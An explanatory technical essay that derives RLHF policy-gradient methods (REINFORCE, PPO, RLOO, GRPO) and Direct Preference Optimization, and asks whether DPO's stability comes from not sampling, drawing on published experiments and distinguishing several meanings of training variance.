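# Does Direct Preference Optimization Reduce Training Variance by Not Sampling from the Model?

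## Preference fine-tuning with and without sampling

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model judges which response in each pair is better. Training on these comparisons makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better ones.

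There are two main ways to fine-tune a language model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to score responses. The language model then generates responses, the scoring model rates them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards those that scored well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO), which uses no separate scoring model and generates no responses during training. It fits the language model directly to the recorded comparisons, much as one would fit a classifier.

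"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" attributes DPO's stability partly to not sampling from the model during training. The claim seems plausible because sampled responses are random, so they give noisy estimates of how to improve the model, and noisy estimates can make training erratic. Whether it is right depends on which noise is meant, how large that noise was to begin with, and what a model loses by learning from responses collected in advance.

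### From preference pairs to a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

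A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The usual way to get from such pairs to a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta r^*),\qquad \Delta r^*=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

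If the two responses have equal rewards, the labeller has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. If one reward is higher by 1, the chance of preferring that response is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. DPO depends on this property.

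RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs by choosing its weights $\phi$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal L_R=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy should then earn a high reward, though not at any price. The reward model is accurate only for responses fairly close to those it learned from, and a policy that chases the score without restraint can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the policy for drifting away from it:

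$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. One can also fold the charge into the reward, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) do in *Back to Basics*:

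$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The objective is then simply the average of $R$ over responses that the policy itself generates.

### Where reinforcement learning has to sample

Improving the policy requires the gradient of that average, that is, the direction in which to move the weights. An exact calculation would run over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of a hundred tokens, so nobody can do it. Nor can one differentiate through the act of picking a token, because tokens are discrete. The way out is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient back into an average over responses:

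$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

($R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this produces averages to zero.) REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient by drawing a few responses from the policy and averaging the bracketed expression over them. Any such estimate is called a policy gradient, and generating training responses from the current policy is called on-policy sampling.

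The estimate is correct on average and can be far off in any one update. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts this down to the small number of responses behind each update, together with the randomness of generation. Suppose that a policy has two responses to some prompt, with rewards 10 and 11. Whichever one comes out, REINFORCE pushes its probability up, the worse one nearly as hard as the better one, and only the average over many draws favours the better. If one first subtracts 10.5 from both rewards, every single draw pushes in the right direction. The subtracted value is a baseline:

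$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The baseline $b$ is meant to lower the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its mean. The mean is unchanged because $\mathbb E[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$ for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. The difference $R-b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the policy usually does on that prompt.

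One baseline that is easy to compute is the running average of all rewards so far. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call the policy's expected reward on the prompt the optimal baseline, which is nearly true. The baseline that exactly minimises the variance is an average that weights each reward by the squared length of $\nabla\log\pi$ for that response. The policy's expected reward is unknown, and the later methods differ mostly in how they estimate it.

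Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, learns the baseline. A second network $V$, the value function, looks at the prompt and the tokens so far, $s_t$, and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of each token is then

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

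where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ (the drift charge at every token, plus the reward model's score at the last one) and $\gamma$, a discount on later rewards, is normally 1 for language models. The purpose of the value function is to give every token its own baseline. The setting $\lambda$ trades noise against error: at $\lambda=1$ the estimate uses the whole reward that actually followed, and at lower values it leans on the network's predictions, which are steadier but can be wrong.

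PPO has another well-known part, a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy. With $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the batch, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb E_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

Clipping makes it safe to take several steps on the same batch. In seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other limit. Those policies started from scratch, though, unlike a language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

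The value function is expensive, since it is usually a network about as large as the policy, and PPO then has up to four large models in memory at once. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does without it. The policy generates $k$ responses to the same prompt, and each one takes the average reward of the others as its baseline:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

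Every prompt gets a fresh baseline, computed from rewards that training needs anyway. Each response's baseline excludes that response's own reward, so the estimate remains unbiased.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works on a similar plan. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

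which then goes into PPO's clipped objective, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. The purpose is to keep PPO's machinery and drop its value function; the DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question. As Lambert shows, GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. The division is the real difference. It gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards hardly vary, such as questions that the policy answers almost always rightly or almost always wrongly.

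All these methods, from the simplest baseline to GRPO, still sample from the model and try to reduce the noise that sampling introduces. DPO trains without sampling from the model.

### How DPO does without it

The derivation begins with the same KL-penalised objective, now for any reward $r$ and any policy $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac1\beta r(x,y)\Big].$$

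Now define a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy, in closed form. Each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e\approx 2.7$, relative to its odds under the reference model.

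This is of no direct use, because $Z(x)$ is again a sum over every possible response. But one can read the equation the other way round. Let $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be the log-ratio of the probabilities that a policy $\pi$ and the reference model give to a response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

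The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ therefore depends on the best policy and the reference model alone:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big]\Big).$$

All that remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and make the recorded choices as probable as possible, exactly as one would for a reward model:

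$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ for the reward that the policy implies. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

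A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair's contribution to the step. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, with $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the preferred response's implied reward is higher by 1 and the weight falls to about 0.27. Pairs that the implied rewards still rank wrongly have weights above one half. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

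The REINFORCE gradient is an average over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, a distribution that changes with every update and can be sampled only by generating text. DPO instead averages over a fixed dataset $\mathcal D$. It needs the log-probabilities of existing responses, which the policy and the reference model compute exactly, without a baseline or value function. DPO updates are still somewhat noisy because each uses a batch of perhaps 64 pairs rather than the whole dataset. The formula alone does not show whether this noise is smaller than a policy gradient's.

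The responses in the dataset were also sampled from a language model, but before training began. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard recipe as sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model, collecting labels, and then training. For an experiment on film reviews, they had a fine-tuned model write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, for a total of 150,000 pairs. Many datasets come from other models. The summarisation pairs in the same paper came from a different but similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model that they do not identify. For dialogue, they first trained a reference model on the preferred responses so that it would more closely resemble the model that produced the data. The source can differ much more from the reference model. Lambert reports that the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3,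 two open models, took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from another with 0.6 billion.

### Three variances behind the word "stable"

Suppose that someone calls one training method more stable than another. There are at least three quantities that this could be about.

Gradient variance, which baselines are meant to reduce, is how much the gradient estimate for a single update varies around its mean. One way to estimate it is to hold the weights fixed at some point in training and compute the gradient on a hundred different batches. Each batch would contain newly generated responses for REINFORCE, or different preference pairs from the existing dataset for DPO. If the hundred gradients are nearly the same, the variance is low.

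Run-to-run variance is how much finished models differ when they are trained from the same starting model, on the same data and with the same settings, but with different random seeds. If a team trains five models this way and judges prefer them to a fixed opponent in 59 to 61 per cent of comparisons, the variance is low. A range of 45 to 70 per cent would make a single published result unreliable. Large gradient variance doesn't necessarily cause large run-to-run variance, because the noise can average out over thousands of small steps.

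Estimator variance is how much the trained policy would change from one dataset to another drawn from the same sources. Suppose a company trains on 20,000 comparisons and gets a policy that uses bullet points heavily. If it had drawn a different 20,000 prompts and response pairs from the same sources, it might have got a policy that didn't.

If DPO used the whole file at every step and always began from the same starting point, training would involve no randomness, so gradient variance and run-to-run variance would both be zero. Variance from the data would remain, because the policy would still depend on which 20,000 comparisons the company happened to buy. RLHF has the same dependence through its reward model.

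People often use "stable" for any of these, and for other things too. Rafailov and colleagues say high-variance policy gradients can make PPO unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues use PPO's "stability across iterations" to mean small changes to the policy from one update to the next. People also call training stable when its curve is smooth, though a run with a smooth curve can still end with a bad result.

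Variance can also mean the spread of rewards among a policy's responses to one prompt, which is different from noise. On a maths question with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the spread is largest when the policy is right half the time and zero when it is always right. The policy gradient on a single prompt equals the covariance between the reward and $\nabla\log\pi$, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all get the same reward. Xu and Ding criticise GRPO on this ground, because a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong gives advantages of exactly zero and wastes the computation. Their method samples prompts more often when the estimated success rate is near one half, where the spread is largest. But a larger spread also makes a gradient estimate from a few samples noisier. Lowering gradient variance at a given spread is therefore helpful,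 but if the variance is low because the spread is small, the policy may have stopped learning.

### The loss and the source of the responses

DPO's derivation specifies the loss to minimise but does not require the pairs to be generated before training. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a reward model or other judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a step on the DPO loss for that pair before generating the next. The gradient formula is the one above, but each step uses a new pair, which brings back the randomness of generation. Conversely, one can compute a policy gradient from old responses by multiplying each by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO's $\rho_t$ is such a ratio, computed for each token.

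*DeepSeekMath* makes the same separation in general terms. It writes each method's gradient as a weighted sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ terms and separates three choices: where the responses come from, what supplies the reward, and which formula turns the reward into a weight on each term. One of its examples, rejection sampling fine-tuning, doesn't involve preferences and trains only on responses that reached the correct answer. The ordinary version samples responses from the supervised model, while the online version samples them from the current policy.

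| Training rule | Responses collected beforehand | Responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the correct responses | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Online rejection sampling fine-tuning |
| DPO loss | DPO as first published | Online DPO |
| Policy gradient | Possible with importance weights | REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO, GRPO |

The two columns are the ends of a range. Training is offline if the responses are fixed in advance, online if the policy regenerates them at every update, and semi-online if the policy regenerates them only after several updates on the same batch. In practice, reinforcement learning is often slightly less than fully online. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch of responses as common, and any steps after the first use responses from a slightly outdated policy. The DeepSeekMath run took a single step per batch.

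*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses "offline" and "online" to describe when the responses were collected, and "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe which model wrote them. Pairs that the reference model generated are offline, but they are also on-policy at the first update, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. They become off-policy as the policy changes. The Qwen pairs were never on-policy for Olmo 3 or SmolLM3. Distribution shift is the gap between the responses in the data and those the policy now produces. A related property, coverage, is how well a dataset includes the responses that a good policy would give. A dataset with poor coverage may contain no evidence about the responses that training is making more likely.

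PPO and ordinary DPO therefore differ in at least the training rule and the source of the responses. If PPO performs better, the cause may be its fresh responses or its separate reward model. If DPO trains more smoothly, that may be because it generates nothing or because its loss resembles a classifier's. Isolating the effect of sampling requires keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the responses, which is the difference between the table's two columns.

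## The view that dropping sampling makes training steadier

In the abstract of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues call the method stable and computationally light, and say in the same sentence that it needs no sampling from the language model during fine-tuning and little tuning of settings. It is unclear from this sentence whether they credit the absence of sampling with the stability, the light computation or both. In the introduction, they object to sampling in the training loop because of the computation it requires. Their argument about variance is in section 5.2 and concerns the instability of actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, which train a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor).

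A supporter could argue that a policy gradient is usable only with a good baseline, and that the network supplying PPO's baseline has to learn from the same random responses while the policy keeps changing. On this view, DPO is steadier because it doesn't have to average over newly sampled responses or train a second network that could fail.

### The baseline in the objective

Section 5.2 starts from the reward model $r_\phi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ that belongs to it. Training should bring $\pi_\theta$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$, which means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If one puts in the closed form of $\pi^*$ and multiplies by $-\beta$, this becomes

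$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

This is the RLHF objective with one extra term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as the soft value function of the reference model. An ordinary value function gives the average reward of the reference model's responses to the prompt. The soft value function gives an average skewed towards the higher rewards, and the skew increases as $\beta$ gets smaller. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards 10 and 11, if the reference model gives them equal probability, the soft value is 10.51 at $\beta=10$, 10.62 at $\beta=1$ and 10.93 at $\beta=0.1$.

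The term is the same for every response to a prompt, so leaving it out does not change which policy is best. But the term acts as a baseline, so leaving it out can make the policy gradient much noisier. Suppose that $\beta=1$, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and a single weight $z$ sets the probability of the better response to $\sigma(z)$. Without the term, the gradient estimate from one sampled response is either +5.5 or −5, with an average of 0.25. With the term, the estimate is either 0.19 or 0.31. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation falls from 5.25 to 0.06.

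The term helps even more near the end of training. Once the policy equals $\pi^*$, the reward minus the drift penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response. Subtracting the term then leaves zero, so no sampled response moves the policy. Without the term, each sampled response in the example would still push $z$ by +2.9 or −7.8, even though the policy is already optimal and the pushes average to zero.

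Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, but a trained value function can approximate the term. Rafailov and colleagues say that this function can also be difficult to optimise. They describe another approach from earlier work, subtracting the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt, as a single-sample estimate of the term.

DPO avoids the problem through the form of its reward. Among all the reward functions that imply the same preferences, the implied reward $\hat r_\theta=\beta h_{\pi_\theta}$ is the one whose soft value is zero:

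$$\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\beta\log 1=0.$$

In the example, the best policy's implied rewards are −0.62 and 0.38 instead of 10 and 11. The difference between them is still 1, and there is no baseline left to subtract.

### From baselines to sampling

The algebra is right, but it only partly supports the claim about sampling. A missing baseline does harm only when the developer samples, because the baseline would contribute exactly zero if one could average over every response. But a developer can fix a bad baseline and keep sampling. RLOO does this without a value function, and online DPO needs no baseline at all. The argument therefore applies to PPO but hardly at all to RLOO or online DPO.

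With two responses per prompt, the RLOO estimate is

$$\tfrac12\big[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big]\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

A DPO step on the same pair contains the same difference of gradients, multiplied by a different weight. Comparing two responses to one prompt removes whatever their rewards have in common, whether the policy has just generated them or another model generated them long ago.

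Rafailov and colleagues say that the gradient "could have high variance" without the normalising term, but they do not measure how large the variance is. PPO is usually run with a learned value function, so the damage depends on how badly that function fits. Ahmadian and colleagues later disputed that the variance is large enough to matter when fine-tuning a language model.

Two years after DPO, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) stated the sampling claim more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They contrast PPO and GRPO, which use noisy estimates of the reward, with DPO, whose objective can be calculated from data "without noise". This is true for a single recorded pair, because computing the gradient twice with the same weights gives the same answer, apart from rounding. But the claim is too strong for a whole dataset, since batches still vary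 and some labels may be wrong.

Lanchantin and colleagues caution that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss brings a higher expected reward. In experiments that covered both offline and online versions, they often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this rarer. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, and epsilon keeps the divisor away from zero. They suggest that if epsilon is too small, Adam takes steps of nearly constant length even where the gradient has almost vanished, and those steps are mostly noise. This noise would come from the optimiser, so it could destabilise training with or without sampling.

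Other papers that link DPO with stability give different reasons for it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) attributes it to the absence of a separate value network, which is close to the argument of section 5.2. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes both DPO and PPO as changing the objective to make training steadier than plain REINFORCE. PPO samples from the model, so by that account a method can gain stability without giving up sampling. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes extra instability in RLHF to reward model errors and distribution shift. It also objects to on-policy sampling, but because such sampling is a poor match for a fixed set of preferences, and it criticizes DPO and related methods for having no mechanism to control the policy's drift over repeated passes through the data.

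### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small even then. In their most controlled experiment, the policy had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly what each method was meant to maximise.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and two simpler methods, each with a different setting for how closely the policy should stay to the reference model. The settings were a $\beta$ of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO and a target KL divergence of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, the experimenters recorded the policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. A good method gets a high reward for a given divergence,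 and DPO got the highest reward at every level of divergence.

DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true reward instead of a learned reward model's scores. This is the best experimental evidence for the view, because it rules out reward-model error as the cause of that version's worse trade-off. The problem must have been somewhere in the optimisation. It could have been noisy gradients, a badly fitted value function or poor settings, although Rafailov and colleagues did normalise the rewards and tune one of their two implementations further. They also used 1,024 sampled responses per PPO step, against a default of 64 pairs in a DPO batch. Averaging over 1,024 independent responses makes an estimate's standard deviation 32 times smaller than it is for one response, so sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the gap than it would be with a small batch.

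Results from unlikelihood training, a simpler method than DPO, count against the idea that fixed data is enough to make training steady. The method raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, using the same recorded pairs as DPO and generating no text. Rafailov and colleagues left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless. One sample summary consists almost entirely of the word "when". They attribute the failure to the unrestrained lowering of probabilities, which DPO's weighting limits.

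For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent, each at a sampling temperature of 0. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary (at temperature 0.25) over PPO's (at 0) 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent. The dialogue task had no proper comparison with PPO, because the one publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned base model. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough stand-in, and DPO matched or beat it.

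They also report that DPO is much more robust than PPO to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a finished model chooses tokens. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. PPO's win rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, at worst to the level of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's held up better. This robustness is useful to whoever deploys the model, but it describes how one set of finished weights behaves under different ways of generating text, not how much training runs vary. A method could produce the same model from every random seed, and that model could still write badly at temperature 1.

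Rafailov and colleagues reported neither gradient variance nor run-to-run variance. They did not compare gradients across batches at fixed weights, and they did not repeat DPO or PPO with several seeds and report the spread. In the film-review sweep, they varied the seed only for plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Their experiments show that DPO did well against the PPO of the time, including a four-point lead in summarisation, but they did not estimate how much a second pair of runs would have differed.

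### What fixed data saves

The practical case for fixed data is stronger than the case based on variance. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) set out much of it in *SLiC-HF*, which appeared in the same month as the DPO paper and describes another method that trains on pairs of responses without generating any during training. They point out that PPO's extra networks take up memory, which limits the size of the model that developers can train, and that each optimisation step has to wait while the policy generates its responses one token at a time. On the Reddit task, human judges preferred summaries from their 770-million-parameter model to those from an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66 per cent of comparisons, though their method also used a separate ranking model with 11 billion parameters.

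DPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. Neither the reference model nor the responses change during training, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model. Lambert says this saves half of peak memory. In online training, the reference model has to score each new response.

DPO also takes much less time. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training a 13-billion-parameter model on one preference dataset took three days with PPO on a pod of 256 TPU chips, after about ten hours to train the reward model, whereas DPO took nine hours. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open models, cites "relative simplicity and speed" as the reasons for using a form of DPO to develop its preference data. The final run took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter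 model.

Long tasks make generation even more expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to research agents, citing the high cost of online reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model first made several attempts at each task. *OffSeeker* then paired the two best attempts with the two worst and dropped pairs with equal scores, which left about 21,000 pairs for training. The model still had to generate these attempts, but only once, before DPO training began.

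A fixed file also makes batches repeatable. A developer can train twice on the same pairs in the same order and change only the learning rate, or replace one source of pairs with another. In an online run, a small early change in the weights alters later responses, so the two runs soon train on different text. Lambert values DPO as a controlled setting for testing data in this way and recommends that most practitioners start with it, although he judges online methods to be slightly better.

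The promise that DPO needs little tuning has held up less well. According to Lambert, the field took some time to find out that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. The tests for Tülu 3 included six settings of a DPO variant that divides each log-probability by the length of the response, all on one dataset and from one starting model. The average benchmark score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, compared with 55.7 before preference training. Going from three passes through the data to one, with the other settings unchanged, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. The same comparison included two PPO settings, which scored 54.5 and 55.5. Two settings are too few to call PPO less sensitive, but DPO clearly did not work well at every setting.

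Training on fixed responses can also go wrong even when the loss falls as expected. This happened when Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained one version of their model directly on human comparisons of summaries written by various other models. The model's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. A second version, trained on summaries that their own supervised model had written beforehand and the ranking model had labeled, converged reliably. Neither version generated anything during training. Because both the summaries and the labels differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect that the first version had trouble because it was learning from text unlike its own.

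## The view that sampling noise was never the obstacle

Ahmadian and colleagues accept that policy gradients can be very noisy in theory, but they doubt that this matters in practice when the policy is a language model that has already had pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. If they are right, the baseline argument for DPO concerns a minor problem, and developers gain little stability by giving up sampling. They recommend keeping sampling and dropping most of PPO.

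Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the studies in which REINFORCE failed on language started from a random or weakly trained policy, which spreads its probability over a huge number of tokens. A fine-tuned model has just as large a vocabulary but puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In a Llama model fine-tuned for dialogue, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that from the second token onwards the most probable token had about 60 per cent of the probability and the top 16 had over 90 per cent. They infer that destructively large and erratic gradients are unlikely in this setting, so it makes no sense to accept bias in exchange for lower variance.

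Concentration on its own explains less than this suggests. A language model gives every token a score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities $p_v$. For a sampled token, the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the logits has an average squared length of $1-\sum_v p_v^2$. This is almost exactly 1 if the policy spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens. It is about 0.64 if the top token always has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is spread thinly over the other tokens, and about 0.4 if six tokens in ten are certain and the other four are drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. So the concentration that Ahmadian and colleagues measured would reduce this source of noise by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5, at least at the logits. Sampled responses also still differ greatly from one another. If the top token has a 60 per cent chance at every step, the chance of sampling the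 top token 60 times in a row is about one in 20 trillion.

A good starting point may help more by allowing small training steps. The policy already gives decent answers, so it needs only small changes, and with small steps the errors of successive updates can average out.

### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their view by removing parts of PPO. They started with $\lambda$, which sets PPO's trade-off between variance and bias, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, so the best setting was $\lambda=1$, which has the highest variance and no bias from the value function.

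Clipping mattered very little. It was active less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and training went about as well without it. Also removing the probability ratio $\rho_t$ improved results slightly, if anything. In the robotics tasks of Schulman and colleagues, by contrast, PPO without clipping had done worse than a random policy. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned language model changes so slowly between updates that clipping is unnecessary.

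With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or ratio, PPO is a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline for every token. REINFORCE is simpler still, because it treats the whole response as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods with RLOO and DPO on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged 1,000 test responses from each model against the summary or preferred response in the dataset, with these win rates in per cent:

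| Method | Summaries (Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters) | Dialogue (Pythia, 6.9 billion) | Dialogue (Llama, 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
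| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three comparisons, and so did the plain policy gradient, by 2.8 to 20.3 points. If noisy gradients had been limiting PPO's performance, removing its protections against noise should have made the results worse.

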